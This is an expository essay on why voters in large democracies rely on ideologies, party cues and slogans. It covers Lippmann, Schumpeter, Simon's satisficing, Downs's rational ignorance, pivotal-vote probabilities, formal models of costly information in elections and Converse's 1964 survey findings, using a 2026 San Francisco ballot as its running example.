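# Why people fall back on ideologies and soundbites: the cost of thinking and the limits of deliberation in large democracies

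## What it costs to judge a public question: the problem up to 1955

Citizens of a large democracy vote on more questions than they have time to study, and a single vote almost never decides the result. Most people save effort by following a party, holding to an ideology, or repeating a phrase they remember from the news. The beliefs they pick up this way can be false and still last for decades. Since the 1920s, political scientists, economists and psychologists have studied how a person reaches a judgement with the effort he or she is willing to spend, and what changes as more people must decide together.

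San Francisco's ballot of November 3, 2026 is a good example of the task. The City of San Francisco listed ten city measures and one regional transit measure, and California Choices' nonpartisan online guide, *Ballot Measures for the November 2026 election*, listed fourteen state propositions, for a total of twenty-five yes-or-no questions. One was whether private cars may drive on the Great Highway in Sunset Dunes Park. Others concerned a public bank, a property tax to pay for city transit, bonds for immunology research, identity checks for voters and a one-time wealth tax on billionaires. Californians were also choosing a governor and several other statewide officers that day, according to CBS News' *What's on California's ballot in the 2026 midterm election?* (2026).

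A resident with five free hours to prepare would have twelve minutes per measure and no time for the governor's race. For every city measure, the city posted the full legal text, a statement by its controller, and an official argument on each side, and few people could read all of these in twelve minutes. Some of the measures also affect each other. Proposition 40 was the wealth tax and Proposition 42 a ban on new state taxes on personal property, so a voter who wanted the wealth tax had to find out what would happen to it if both passed. Voters also heard plenty from the campaigns, which spent nearly $1 billion on the fourteen propositions, a record for state ballot measures, according to CalMatters' *14 propositions are on the California ballot* (2026). California is an extreme case, since its voters have decided more ballot initiatives than those of any other state, according to David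 Wagner's *Feeling overwhelmed by your ballot?* (2026).

*Deliberation* means weighing reasons and evidence, alone or in discussion, before deciding. A voter deliberates about the transit tax by reading its text, checking the controller's figures and arguing it over with a neighbour. The *cognitive cost* of deliberation is the time, attention and mental effort it takes. A *heuristic*, or shortcut, is a simple rule that replaces the full weighing, such as "vote as my party says". The California Choices table of the positions that major organisations took on each proposition makes one such rule easy to follow, since a voter who trusts one of them can copy its column in a few minutes. An *ideology* is a general picture of the good society from which a person can derive positions on many separate issues. A *soundbite* is a political statement short enough to broadcast and remember whole, usually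 without its reasons.

### Pictures of a world out of sight

The American journalist Walter Lippmann stated the problem in something like its modern form in *Public Opinion* (1922). The book begins with an island that had no telegraph cable and was visited by a mail steamer once every sixty days. In September 1914 its English, French and German residents learned that their countries had been at war for over six weeks. They had gone on behaving as friends because their picture of Europe was out of date. Lippmann thought that everyone with opinions on public affairs is in much the same position. The events are too distant and complicated to observe, so people act on a simplified model of them, which he called a "pseudo-environment".

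Lippmann argued that people respond to their picture of the world, but their actions take effect in the world itself. If they act on a picture that is wrong enough, their actions go wrong and they learn from it. Most political opinions, however, are only thoughts or feelings, and Lippmann wrote that in such cases a long time may pass before anyone notices that the picture is false.

He also did not think that training cures it. In September 1919 several United States senators read in a newspaper that American marines had landed on the Adriatic coast under British orders. They first asked for an inquiry into whether the report was true. Within minutes Republicans and Democrats were attacking and defending the landing on party lines, as though the report had been confirmed. An official report a few days later showed that the marines had landed at Italy's request.

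Part of the explanation is time. Lippmann cited two surveys, of college students in New York and of business and professional men in Chicago. In both, 70 to 75 percent of those who replied thought they spent about 15 minutes a day reading newspapers. He warned against taking the figure literally, because such people like to be thought fast readers. But at roughly that rate, the San Francisco voter's five hours equal twenty days of newspaper reading.

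Seeing every person and event freshly and in detail is exhausting, so people notice one familiar trait and fill in the rest from a stock of types, which Lippmann called stereotypes. He supported this with an experiment at a psychology congress in Göttingen. A clown ran into the hall with an armed man behind him, the two fought, a shot went off, and both ran out, all in about twenty seconds. The organisers had staged the scene and photographed it. Of the forty observers who wrote reports, only one got fewer than 20 percent of the main facts wrong, and thirteen got more than half of them wrong. Lippmann concluded that the observers had seen their own stereotype of a brawl, but these figures are evidence only that they made many errors. His conclusion would also need evidence that the errors ran in the direction of the stereotype.

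He also argued that stereotypes last because people have built their habits and social standing around them, and so take a challenge to a stereotype as an attack on themselves. People may therefore work to defend a belief they first adopted to save effort.

Three years later, in *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann (1925) wrote more bluntly about the citizen's duties. He said that public business was his main interest and took up most of his time, yet he could not form an opinion worth having on every question before the country, and he had never met a president or a professor who could. He asked how a voter was to know whether to think about Brooklyn's subways or the Manchurian Railway on Thursday. He thought the ideal of an "omnicompetent" citizen was as unattainable as ballet is for a fat man, and that pursuing it only produced disappointment.

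Lippmann did not think much of better schooling, the usual remedy. One civics textbook he read covered twelve problems of the city in eleven pages without explaining how a person with a job and children was to keep up with them. By the time pupils could vote, the problems would have changed. The other popular remedy was more voting, through initiatives, referendums and direct primaries. Lippmann pointed out that the eligible electorate had trebled since 1896, while turnout at presidential elections had fallen from about 81 percent to 52 percent in 1920. He overstated the strength of that comparison, because 1920 was the first presidential election in which women could vote in every state, and some of the fall probably came from new voters who had not yet formed the habit of voting. But his argument does not depend on it. If voters lack the time to master the questions they already have, more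 questions will leave them more bored and readier to follow along.

Lippmann also thought that large electorates depend on slogans. A man building a house makes a hundred connected judgements, while a voter makes only a pencil mark, which is the same whether the reasons behind it are good, bad or absent. To get millions of people with different reasons to make the same mark, leaders use symbols that combine people's feelings but leave out the ideas that came with them. He concluded that the more complex the group, the simpler its common ideas have to be. On this account, large-scale agreement consists of slogans, and better-informed voters would not do away with them. In his view, all the public can do is occasionally line up for or against the people who govern.

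The philosopher John Dewey replied in a series of lectures in 1926. He agreed that specialists must carry out the inquiries, but argued that ordinary people need only judge how the results bear on their common life. He also argued that experts who lose contact with the public stop knowing what it needs. He proposed better debate and discussion, rooted in local communities where people meet face to face.

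### The lawyer and his newspaper

The Austrian-born economist Joseph Schumpeter denied that lack of time and access to facts was the whole problem in *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter of his 1942 book *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*. Information was plentiful, he wrote, and it made little difference. He gave the example of a lawyer who applies years of training to a brief and tests every statement in it, but who skips the long arguments in the political news and forgets the rules of evidence he uses for a living. Schumpeter thought educated people's ignorance about politics was, if anything, more shocking than that of the uneducated.

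He attributed this to a lack of responsibility. The typical citizen, he said, spends less disciplined effort on a political problem than on a game of bridge. Bridge players have a definite task and fixed rules. They know what counts as winning, and each mistake hurts their score at once, in front of a partner who can see who made it. A voter has none of this. He belongs to "an unworkable committee, the committee of the whole nation", and no mistake he makes about foreign policy will be traced back to him.

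Schumpeter thought people's judgement weakens gradually as questions move further from their own experience. It is best on matters they deal with personally, such as family, work, hobbies and town. It is fair on local government, at least in places small enough for personal contact. Voters respond quickly to national questions that directly affect their finances, such as tariffs or cash payments, but they take a short-run view. Their judgement is worst on distant questions of national and international policy. He admitted that people can fail to learn even from personal experience, as when they suffered epidemics for centuries without understanding how infection spreads.

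Schumpeter worried that weak judgement leaves room for organised groups to manufacture opinion by the methods of advertising. A pretty picture will not sell a bad cigarette forever, because smokers can tell that it is bad. Voters can seldom try out a policy cheaply, and its effects are harder to judge than a cigarette's. He added in a footnote that the limits of such manipulation might show more clearly if referendums were more common. Lippmann, by contrast, expected frequent voting to leave people readier to follow.

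Schumpeter measured none of this. His case rests on comparisons that readers can check against their own conduct. It is persuasive up to a point, but it doesn't show how much of the citizen's ignorance comes from lack of responsibility and how much from lack of time. This matters in practice because a paid day of briefing should improve judgement if the obstacle is time, but will help little if the obstacle is responsibility, unless people also feel that their decision counts. Schumpeter expected lectures, classes and discussion groups to have small but not zero effects.

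### Good enough

Lippmann and Schumpeter both thought careless political thinking fell short of some fuller kind of reasoning. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who also worked on economics and psychology, asked whether anybody reasons in that fuller way. He was criticizing the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows every option, can put a value on every possible outcome, can rank all outcomes consistently, and either knows which outcome each option will bring or can assign probabilities to them. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in any complex choice. He proposed starting instead from the information and computing capacity that people have, a view he later called *bounded rationality*.

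Simon's central simplification is to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of grading them finely. A man selling his house, for example, decides that he will accept any offer of at least $15,000. Simon gave two reasons why the seller might treat offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike, even though $25,000 is better. Offers often arrive one at a time, and he must accept or refuse each before he sees the next. And if each extra dollar matters less to him than the one before, a yes-or-no scale may be a fair approximation of what he cares about. Simon soon called taking the first option that is good enough *satisficing*.

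Most of the saving comes from a narrower search. The chooser starts with a rough idea of where each option leads, picks some plainly satisfactory outcomes, and gathers information only about the options that might lead there. In chess, a player looks for a move that seems to reach a clearly won position, checks the opponent's possible replies, and drops the move if one of them spoils it. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. Sixteen further moves, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal sequences, but with this procedure he had to examine fewer than one hundred.

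He noted that this works only if the clearly won positions make up a good share of the positions that are in fact won. Otherwise the player will keep searching for signs that rarely appear. The same condition applies to a voter who decides that a measure is good enough if the teachers' union backs it and the tax is small. The rule takes little effort, and it serves the voter to the extent that these signs accompany results the voter would want. Researchers did not seriously test whether they do until the 1990s.

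### Forty-one numbers instead of a million

Simon showed that exact calculation is out of reach in chess, and the same is true for a ballot. A voter might have to weigh twenty yes-or-no claims, such as "the wealth tax will raise what its backers expect" or "identity checks will turn away many eligible voters". Because the claims may depend on one another, answering every question about them exactly requires a probability for every combination of true and false. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations. The probabilities must add up to one, so the last follows from the others, which leaves 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 numbers to specify. Writing them down at one per second would take about twelve days.

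Now suppose that all twenty claims depend on a single hidden variable, which is whether the left's or the right's general picture of society is accurate. The reasoner needs one number for the probability that the left's picture is accurate. For each claim he needs two more, its probability if the left's picture is accurate and its probability if the right's is. That makes 1 + 2 × 20 = 41 numbers.

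| Yes-or-no claims | Every combination | One left/right variable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 21 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 41 |
| 25 (the San Francisco ballot) | 33,554,431 | 51 |

Each extra claim doubles the number in the middle column and adds two to the number in the last. An ideology compresses the possibilities in this sense, by replacing a very large table of separate possibilities with one general picture and a short list of what that picture implies.

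Treating every claim as unrelated to the rest would require even fewer numbers, only twenty, but the voter would have to study all twenty claims because learning about one would reveal nothing about the others. With the hidden variable, evidence about one claim also bears on the others, which probably saves the voter more effort than the reduction in numbers does. Suppose a voter thinks the two pictures equally likely. The wealth-tax claim has a probability of 0.8 under the left's picture and 0.3 under the right's, and the claim about identity checks has 0.7 and 0.2, so the voter starts by giving the identity-check claim a probability of 45 percent. Then the voter gets solid evidence that the wealth tax does raise what its backers expect. The probability of the left's picture rises from 50 to about 73 percent, and that of the identity-check claim rises to 56 percent, although the voter has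 learned nothing about identity checks.

If the two claims are either both true or both false, that inference is efficient. If they are unrelated, the eleven points are pure error. The compression loses every case in which the issues do not align. It also cannot represent links between particular measures. A voter may think Proposition 40 worth passing only if Proposition 42 fails, but in the model, once the side is fixed, the truth of one claim has no bearing on any other.

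A less crude picture would need little extra storage. Adding a second two-valued variable, say for social as opposed to economic questions, raises the total for twenty claims from 41 numbers to 83. Storage is therefore unlikely to be what keeps political argument on a single left-right line. More plausible obstacles seem to be gathering the evidence to fill in the extra numbers and finding parties that divide along the second line.

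Another way to shorten the table is to record only the direct links between claims. This can cut the storage enormously while keeping the exceptions, but it can make the reasoning difficult. Computing the exact probability of one claim from what is known about the others is, in general, NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular set of ballot measures may be easy. With a single left/right variable, the calculation is always easy, because it only requires multiplying along the list once for each side and comparing the results.

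### Putting a price on thinking

Simon's seller never works out what further searching would cost him, and Simon counted that as a merit of the procedure. In the 2010s cognitive scientists, Thomas Griffiths and Falk Lieder among them, developed a formal version that puts the cost in. In *resource-rational analysis* the best way to decide is the procedure whose expected benefit, minus its cost of thinking, is highest:

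best procedure = the *h* that maximises (expected benefit of *h* − cost of *h*)

A method of deciding that often errs can still be the best one to use if it saves enough time. Suppose, with invented figures, that two hours of study gives a voter an 85 percent chance of choosing the side he would favour if he knew everything, that copying a trusted endorsement takes two minutes and gives 75 percent, and that guessing takes no time and gives 50 percent. If the value of a correct choice is measured by the minutes the voter would give up for it, copying beats guessing once that value exceeds eight minutes, and study beats copying only when it exceeds 1,180 minutes, or nearly twenty hours. Between those two values, copying is the rational method, even though it gives the wrong choice a quarter of the time. In 1957 Anthony Downs took up the question of what a correct vote is worth to the person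 who casts it.

Users of this analysis acknowledge that it can make almost any behaviour look optimal if theorists can choose whatever cost of thinking fits it. The analysis therefore supports definite conclusions only where researchers measure that cost separately or show that it predicts a new choice.

It is harder to explain who does the maximising, because a person who compared all possible procedures before each decision would use more effort than the comparison could save. The usual answer is that people learn good procedures from experience and then apply them without calculation. This fits the house seller, who gets no offers if he asks too much, and the bridge player, who loses the hand if he plays badly. It fits voters less well, because someone who has copied the wrong endorsement for thirty years may never find out.

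## 1957: ignorance and ideology as ways to save on information

In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), the American economist Downs treated politics as a market. In his model, parties are teams of people who want office for its income, prestige and power, and they offer whatever policies will win votes. Citizens vote for the party whose policies would do them the most good. Downs called all these people rational, meaning only that they pursue their goals without wasting effort.

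Downs began with a world in which everybody knows everything without spending time or money to learn it. Voters there compare what they gained from the government's actions in the last term with what the opposition would have given them. Nobody can change anybody's mind, and parties give every citizen's preferences the same weight. Downs then dropped the assumption of full knowledge. Some voters become unsure which party suits them, which gives others a reason to persuade them, and persuaders pass on only the facts that help their own side. This can mislead a voter without any false statements. Persuasion costs money, so people with money gain more influence than their one vote gives them, and a government that wants votes has good reason to listen to them.

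### Ideologies as samples

Downs thought the time needed just to compare all the policies on which parties differ was "staggering". Voters also lack the information to judge many of the differences they notice, and they cannot know what problems the next government will face. But a voter can treat the few points on which the parties' ideologies differ as a sample of all their differences. If he finds that a party's policies usually go with its ideology, he can stop studying policies and compare ideologies instead. The left/right variable saved information in the same way in the example of the twenty ballot claims, except that here the parties supply the two pictures.

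The parties in Downs's model do not care what kind of society results. They produce ideologies to attract voters who want to decide with less effort. Downs admitted that real ideologies probably began with the interests of the people who founded each party, but he thought that parties later become fairly independent of them.

The shortcut works only under three conditions. A party must keep its ideology fairly constant, because voters will think it unreliable if the ideology changes suddenly. Its actions in office must correlate with its ideology, or voters will eventually stop voting by ideology. And the parties' ideologies must differ, because identical ones don't help voters choose. Downs expected competition for votes to make parties meet these conditions.

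The enforcement seems weaker than Downs suggested. Someone who follows an ideology to avoid following policy will have trouble noticing that the policies have drifted away from it. He may find out only from a newspaper or from an opponent who is also trying to persuade him.

Downs's own account of party competition also implies that parties' ideologies may not differ enough to help voters. He placed voters on a line from 0 (left) to 100 (right) and started one party at 25 and the other at 75. If most voters are near the middle, both parties move towards 50, because each gains more votes there than it loses when disgusted supporters at its own end stay home. The parties end up much alike, and voters learn little from their ideologies. If most voters cluster near the two ends, the parties stay apart and voters learn a lot from their ideologies, but whichever party wins, half the electorate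 feels that the other half is imposing repugnant policies on it. Ideology therefore saves voters the most effort in a polarised electorate, which is where Downs thought democracy was least stable.

### What a correct vote is worth

Some political information reaches people whether they look for it or not. They hear it on the car radio or from friends, or read it in a newspaper at the barber's. Downs called this the stream of "free" information and asked how much more than this a citizen should acquire. His rule was the economist's usual one, that a person should go on learning as long as the expected return exceeds the cost. For a voter this gives

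value of becoming informed = (gain in the chance of voting right) × (chance of being pivotal) × (stake) − cost

Voting correctly means voting for the party that would in fact do the voter more good. The stake is how much better off he would be if that party won. The formula includes the chance of casting a *pivotal vote*, one that changes the result, because otherwise he gets the same government however he votes.

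With 1,001 voters, one person's vote decides the election when the other 1,000 split 500 to 500. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, the probability of that split is 1000!/(500! × 500!) ÷ 2^1000, or about 0.025. For a large electorate of *N* voters, the probability is about 0.8/√*N*. With 100 million voters, that is 0.00008, or 1 in 12,500.

Suppose that the right result is worth $10,000 to a voter, and that two hours of study would raise his chance of voting right from 50 to 85 percent. The study would have an expected value of about $88 in the electorate of 1,001 and 28 cents in the electorate of 100 million. If they did the sum, most people would study in the smaller electorate and hardly anyone would in the larger one.

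*Rational ignorance* is staying uninformed because one person can expect to gain too little from learning to justify the effort. Downs concluded that it is sensible for most citizens of a large democracy, and not a sign of unpatriotic apathy. Schumpeter had observed that voters take less care than bridge players because they face no consequences from their mistakes. Downs's formula shows how quickly a voter's benefit from choosing carefully shrinks as the electorate grows, even if the voter would suffer badly under the wrong government.

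Downs thought four kinds of people might still become well informed: those who enjoy it, those who expect an extremely close election, those who want to influence other people's votes, and those who want to lobby the government on a particular policy. The people with the most reason to study a policy are therefore often those who want something from it.

Most citizens might nevertheless be better off if everyone were informed, since parties would then have to serve the majority's interests. But each citizen would get that benefit whether or not he studied, and he could not produce it alone if nobody else did. Governments solve the same problem for national defence by making everybody pay taxes. Downs thought they could not compel people to become informed in the same way, because it is hard to measure how well informed a person is or to agree on how much he ought to know, and because interfering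 in private life would probably do more harm than good. Democratic governments had gone no further than making young people take courses in civics, government and history, a remedy Lippmann had already judged inadequate.

### How often one vote decides

The coin-toss figures above overstate the chance that one vote will decide an election, because they assume that the electorate is split exactly evenly, which people rarely know. The assumption matters little in a small electorate but a great deal in a large one.

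| Assumption about the other voters | Chance of being pivotal, 1,001 voters | Chance of being pivotal, 100 million voters |
|---|---|---|
| Each is equally likely to vote either way | 0.025 | 0.00008 |
| Each has exactly a 51 percent chance of backing the leader | 0.021 | about 10^−8,700 |
| The expected margin is zero, but forecasts miss it by about 4 points | 0.016 | 0.0000002 |

The middle row is the source of some very small published estimates. The philosopher Jason Brennan imagined a candidate whose victory was worth $33 billion to the public, and 122 million voters who each had a 50.5 percent chance of supporting her. The expected value of one more vote for her came to about 10^−2650 dollars. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett 2020) uses this example to show how much the estimate depends on the model. The model assumes that voters are independent and that the percentage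 is exactly 50.5, though no real forecaster knows it that precisely. Under these assumptions, the leader's margin is almost certain to be very close to 1.2 million votes, so a tie is practically impossible.

The last row allows for that ignorance. *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave 4 to 5 points as the typical spread of margins in the state that decides the presidency, and the table uses 4. With that much uncertainty, the forecast's probability is spread over millions of possible vote totals, so the chance of any one of them, including a tie, is of the order of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of voters. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman 2024) reported a proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that generalizes this to elections with a single count. If the probability distribution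 of vote shares has a single peak, the chance that one vote decides the election can't be much less than 1/*N* multiplied by twice the underdog's chance of winning. That chance can be far smaller than 1/*N* where the result is almost certain, as it is for the presidential vote in California.

In an American presidential election, a vote can decide the outcome only if the voter's state is tied and its electoral votes are necessary for victory. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplied these two probabilities for each state, using polls from the week before the 2008 election. They estimated that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, and that the chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. For 2016, Gelman (2016) estimated the chance at about 1 in 2 million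 in Nevada, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and nearly zero in states such as Maryland and Wyoming.

The estimated chance that one vote decides a large election stays roughly the same when recounts are taken into account. People sometimes object that one vote can never be decisive, because a result that close goes to a recount. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, with about 2.8 million votes cast, Al Franken trailed by 215 in the first count and won by 312 in the last. But since a recount makes the winner of a close race uncertain, one extra vote slightly raises the chance of victory at many margins instead of deciding the result at just one. These small increases add up to roughly the same total.

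If a vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of mattering, the two hours of study that were worth 28 cents are worth less than a hundredth of a cent. Even much quicker ways of deciding become hard to justify. In the earlier example, copying a trusted endorsement beat guessing once a correct choice was worth eight minutes of the voter's time. At those odds, a correct choice is worth eight minutes only if the right result is worth 480 million minutes to him, or about 900 years.

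The argument implies that a self-interested voter should skip the endorsement, the controller's report, and voting itself. Yet turnout in American presidential elections ran at around 52 to 62 percent for some ninety years, according to *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (Meir and Ghalme, 2025). People who vote must either get something from it besides a chance of changing the result or misjudge that chance. There is some evidence that they misjudge it. Meir and Ghalme cite a large field experiment in which people substantially overestimated the likelihood of a narrow margin.

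Downs's account of ideology has the same difficulty, since learning an ideology takes some effort. The account still works if people pick up an ideology along with their free information. But then a person's ideology is probably the one he happened to get from his friends, his family and his usual news, and he has never compared it with the others.

### Many barely informed voters

Downs thought that because voters are ignorant, government would serve the majority less well than if they were informed. Martinelli (2003), in *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, accepted that each voter in a large electorate will learn almost nothing, and asked whether the election must then do no better than a coin toss.

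In his model, voters choose between two options that are equally likely to be the better one. A few partisans on each side always vote the same way. The rest, the moderates, each gain a stake *r* if the better option wins. Before voting, a moderate receives a signal that points to the better option with probability 1/2 + *x*, and he chooses *x* anywhere from 0 (a guess) to 1/2 (certainty). This accuracy costs him *C*(*x*) = *x*^γ, with γ greater than 1. The higher γ is, the less it costs to do slightly better than guessing. With a stake of 1, a signal that is right 51 percent of the time costs a thousandth of the stake if γ is 1.5 and a millionth if γ is 3.

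Each voter raises *x* until a little more accuracy would cost as much as it is worth:

γ*x*^(γ−1) = (chance of being pivotal) × *r*

As the electorate grows, the chance of being pivotal falls towards zero, and so does *x*. Downs was right about the individual.

The result depends on the total, however. In a simple case with no partisans, where each of *N* voters is right with probability 1/2 + *x*, the better option leads by 2*xN* votes on average. Luck typically shifts the margin by about √*N* votes in either direction. The better option wins reliably only if its average lead is large compared with this shift, which requires *x* to shrink more slowly than 1/√*N* as *N* grows.

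If a nearly evenly split electorate becomes a hundred times larger, the chance of being pivotal falls by a factor of ten, and so does 1/√*N*. If γ is 1.5, the equation above makes each voter cut *x* by a factor of a hundred, so the lead shrinks relative to the luck and the election gets closer to a coin toss. If γ is 2, each voter cuts *x* by a factor of ten, and the lead and the luck stay in proportion. If γ is 3, each voter cuts *x* by a factor of only about three, and the lead grows relative to the luck. This growth is slightly slower than the calculation implies, because a larger lead makes ties rarer, which discourages learning a little more.

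Martinelli proved that, as the electorate grows without limit, the chance that the better option wins tends to 1/2 if γ is below 2 and to 1 if γ is above 2. If γ is exactly 2 it tends to a value in between, about 0.74 when the stake is 1 and there are hardly any partisans. His equation gives these figures for a stake of 1 and no partisans:

| Cost of accuracy | Each voter right (1,001 voters) | Better option wins (1,001 voters) | Each voter right (100 million) | Better option wins (100 million) |
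|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*^1.5 | 50.03% | 50.7% | 50.0000003% | 50.002% |
| *x*^2 | 51.0% | 74.2% | 50.003% | 74.1% |
| *x*^3 | 53.2% | 98.0% | 50.018% | 99.99% |

In the bottom row, each voter is right only slightly more often than chance, yet the electorate is almost never wrong. The better option leads by about 37,000 votes out of 100 million on average, while luck typically shifts the margin by about 10,000. This is the principle of Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, in which a majority of independent voters who are each slightly more often right than wrong becomes almost surely right as their number grows. Condorcet took the voters' accuracy as given, whereas in Martinelli's model it depends on the effort they put into becoming informed.

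In both the *x*^2 and the *x*^3 cases, one person deciding alone would gather enough information to be completely certain, because his vote always decides the outcome, and three voters do worse than one. As more people join, the chance of a right decision rises again with *x*^3 but keeps falling with *x*^2, so in the *x*^2 case any larger electorate does worse than one person.

Martinelli thought it plausible that the first pieces of information take little effort to acquire, since people need only give a little attention to what reaches them anyway. He did not measure γ. If even the first piece takes some fixed effort per unit of accuracy, then once the electorate passes a certain size, nobody acquires any information and the election is a coin toss. If the first pieces take no effort, the chance of the right result tends to 1 as the electorate grows, however much effort the rest take.

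Another of Martinelli's results counts against the model as a description of real elections. In the model, voters keep learning only while they have some chance of deciding the election, so the winning margin must shrink to almost nothing as the electorate grows. But American presidential candidates usually win the popular vote by millions. The most likely reason is that real voters' errors are not independent. Voters read the same newspapers and hear the same advertisements, so they often make the same mistakes, and adding more voters does not cancel these out. Martinelli noted that shared sources would change the analysis but left them out.

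### Where the pooling fails

The voters in that model all need the same effort to learn, whereas a tax lawyer can judge a wealth tax much more easily than most people can. Triossi (2008), in *Costly information acquisition. Part I*, let the effort differ and found that the chance of the right result generally falls to one half as the electorate grows. A smaller share of voters learn anything, and those who do learn less. Both quantities fall roughly in proportion to the chance of being pivotal, so average accuracy falls with the square of that chance. In an electorate a hundred times larger, average accuracy is a hundred times lower but the effect of luck is only ten times smaller, as with the *x*^1.5 voters. The election recovers only if marginal effort, where it is near zero, rises very slowly both as a voter seeks more accuracy and as one moves from the voters who learn most easily to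 the next. Triossi's model fits known facts better because only a small part of its electorate is informed, which gives some reason to take its pessimistic result more seriously than Martinelli's optimistic one.

Abstention might help, because uninformed people could leave the decision to the informed. Martinelli (2011), in *Ignorance and Naivete in Large Elections*, found that it does if everybody is fully rational. Most people then stay home, a small informed fraction votes, and the better option wins. He then added some "naive" voters, who know how others tend to vote but do not realise that those votes carry information about which option is better, so they see no reason to abstain when they know nothing. If getting information always takes some effort, their votes outweigh the informed ones, turnout is large, and whichever option people favoured beforehand wins. The better option wins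 again if some voters get their information without effort and certain other conditions hold. When everybody is rational and information takes effort to get, turnout shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. Real turnout looks more like the case where naive voters decide the result, though people vote for many reasons that the model omits.

In a recent working paper, *On Political Information and Culture*, Heese found a previously unnoticed problem in Martinelli's original model. In Martinelli's main case, the two options are equally likely to be better before anyone learns anything. Suppose instead that option A starts with, say, a three-quarters chance of being better. Voters who learn nothing then all vote for A. If there are many of them, A wins comfortably even when B is better, so a voter who has found out that B is better will almost never change the result. If more people study,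 B gets more votes when it is better, those races become closer, and studying becomes more worthwhile for each person. Heese's voters may therefore have more reason to learn when others are informed, whereas Downs's citizen had less, because he could benefit from their knowledge without learning anything himself.

The same electorate with the same costs can therefore settle in a state where people learn enough for the better option to win almost every time, or in one where they learn very little and, as the electorate grows, A wins almost every time, whether or not it is the better option. The second state exists however little the first bits of information cost, unless the two options look exactly equal beforehand. It also exists in small groups, and Heese gives an example with 21 voters and a cost of *x*^2.3.

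Heese suggests that this may explain the limited effects that a 2019 meta-analysis found for campaigns to inform voters. A leaflet makes it easier for one person to learn, but it does not change what he expects others to know. This explanation is possible, but the model does not test it against simpler ones, such as voters forgetting the leaflet or distrusting whoever sent it.

### Voters who care about everyone

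The calculations so far count only what the voter himself stands to gain. Many people say they vote for the good of the country, and if they mean it, the results change a great deal. To such a voter, an election that affects eight million people matters twice as much as one that affects four million. His stake therefore grows with the population, while his chance of deciding the election shrinks. If that chance is about one divided by the population, the two effects cancel.

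Barnett turned this into a proof with two conditions. The better candidate must bring the average citizen a benefit of more than twice the cost of voting, and the chance of casting a decisive vote must be at least 1 divided by the number of citizens. The factor of two arises because a single vote can only make or break a tie, which he assumes a coin toss would settle. In his example, one candidate would spend the federal government's revenue 5 percent more efficiently than the other, which would be worth about $500 a citizen. At the minimum chance of being decisive, a vote for that candidate is worth $250 to the public, far more than an hour of most people's time. Barnett agrees with Downs that voting would hardly ever be rational for a wholly self-interested person.

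The same reasoning applies to becoming informed. Suppose each citizen has $500 at stake and the chance of casting the deciding vote is 1 divided by the number of citizens. By Downs's formula, raising the chance of voting right from 50 to 60 percent is then worth $50 to a citizen who cares about the others as much as about themselves, whether the country has a million citizens or 300 million. Such a citizen has good reason to spend an evening reading. A larger stake also improves the result in Martinelli's model. In the *x*^2 case, multiplying the stake by ten raises the limiting chance that the better option wins from 74 to about 96 percent. If the stake grows in proportion to the electorate, the chance tends to 1 for every γ above 1.

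This is a serious answer to the claim that ignorance is the only rational course, but it depends on the election and on how much people care about others. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at one cent of his own gets 50 cents from the evening's reading instead of $50. A Californian has almost no chance of deciding the presidency, but may have a reasonable chance of deciding a close state proposition. And if one candidate's policies help the countryside about as much as the other's help the cities, the average benefit of electing the better candidate may be close to zero. Gelman, who has argued for this view with Aaron Edlin and Noah Kaplan, claims only that voting can be rational for people who care about others when an election is close and the stakes are high. He does not say that this is why most people vote.

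Caring about everyone does not make a voter right. In Barnett's example, a vote with a 60 percent chance of going to the better candidate is worth $50 to the public. At 50 percent it is worth nothing, and at 45 percent it costs the public $25, so that voter would do more good by staying home. Voters can't tell from their concern for others which case they are in, and they have as strong a motive to vote when they are confidently mistaken as when they are well informed. Several writers, including Brennan and the economist Bryan Caplan, argue against voting on these grounds. Caplan holds that people indulge comfortable errors because the errors do them no personal harm. In reply, Barnett distinguishes whether voting is rational given the beliefs people actually have from whether it is rational given the beliefs they ought to have. He answers the second question, assuming a well-informed citizen.

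## 1964: how few voters hold an ideology, and what they follow instead

Downs's voter saves effort by comparing the parties' ideologies instead of their policies, but this works only if he knows what those ideologies are. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the American political scientist Philip Converse (1964) tested whether voters had this knowledge, using a survey that questioned the same national sample of adults in 1956, 1958 and 1960.

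In 1956 the interviewers asked people to assess the parties and candidates in their own words. Converse sorted the answers into five levels by how broad a grasp of politics each seemed to show.

| Level | How the person judged parties and candidates | All adults | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideologue | By an abstract yardstick, nearly always liberal against conservative | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Near-ideologue | Mentioned such a yardstick, but made little use of it or seemed unsure what it meant | 9% | 12% |
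| Group interest | By what they would do for farmers, workers, business or some other group | 42% | 45% |
| Nature of the times | By whether the country had enjoyed peace and prosperity under them, or by one isolated policy | 24% | 22% |
| No issue content | Without any reference to policy | 22.5% | 17.5% |

Although Converse sorted voters leniently, fewer than one in six mentioned anything like a left-right scale. Most of the others judged politics by who would gain or lose. Converse thought these people would back their group's side if someone they trusted told them which side it was, but could not work it out for themselves on an unfamiliar question. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man against the rich. Yet when asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, he felt strongly that it should.

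Converse found that the Democrats who voted for Eisenhower in 1952 came disproportionately from the bottom two levels, where hardly anyone thought in liberal and conservative terms. Some group-interest Democrats also voted for him because they admired his war record and honesty, even though they expected him to favour business. These findings count against the view of commentators who had taken his victory as a sign that the public had tired of liberal reform.

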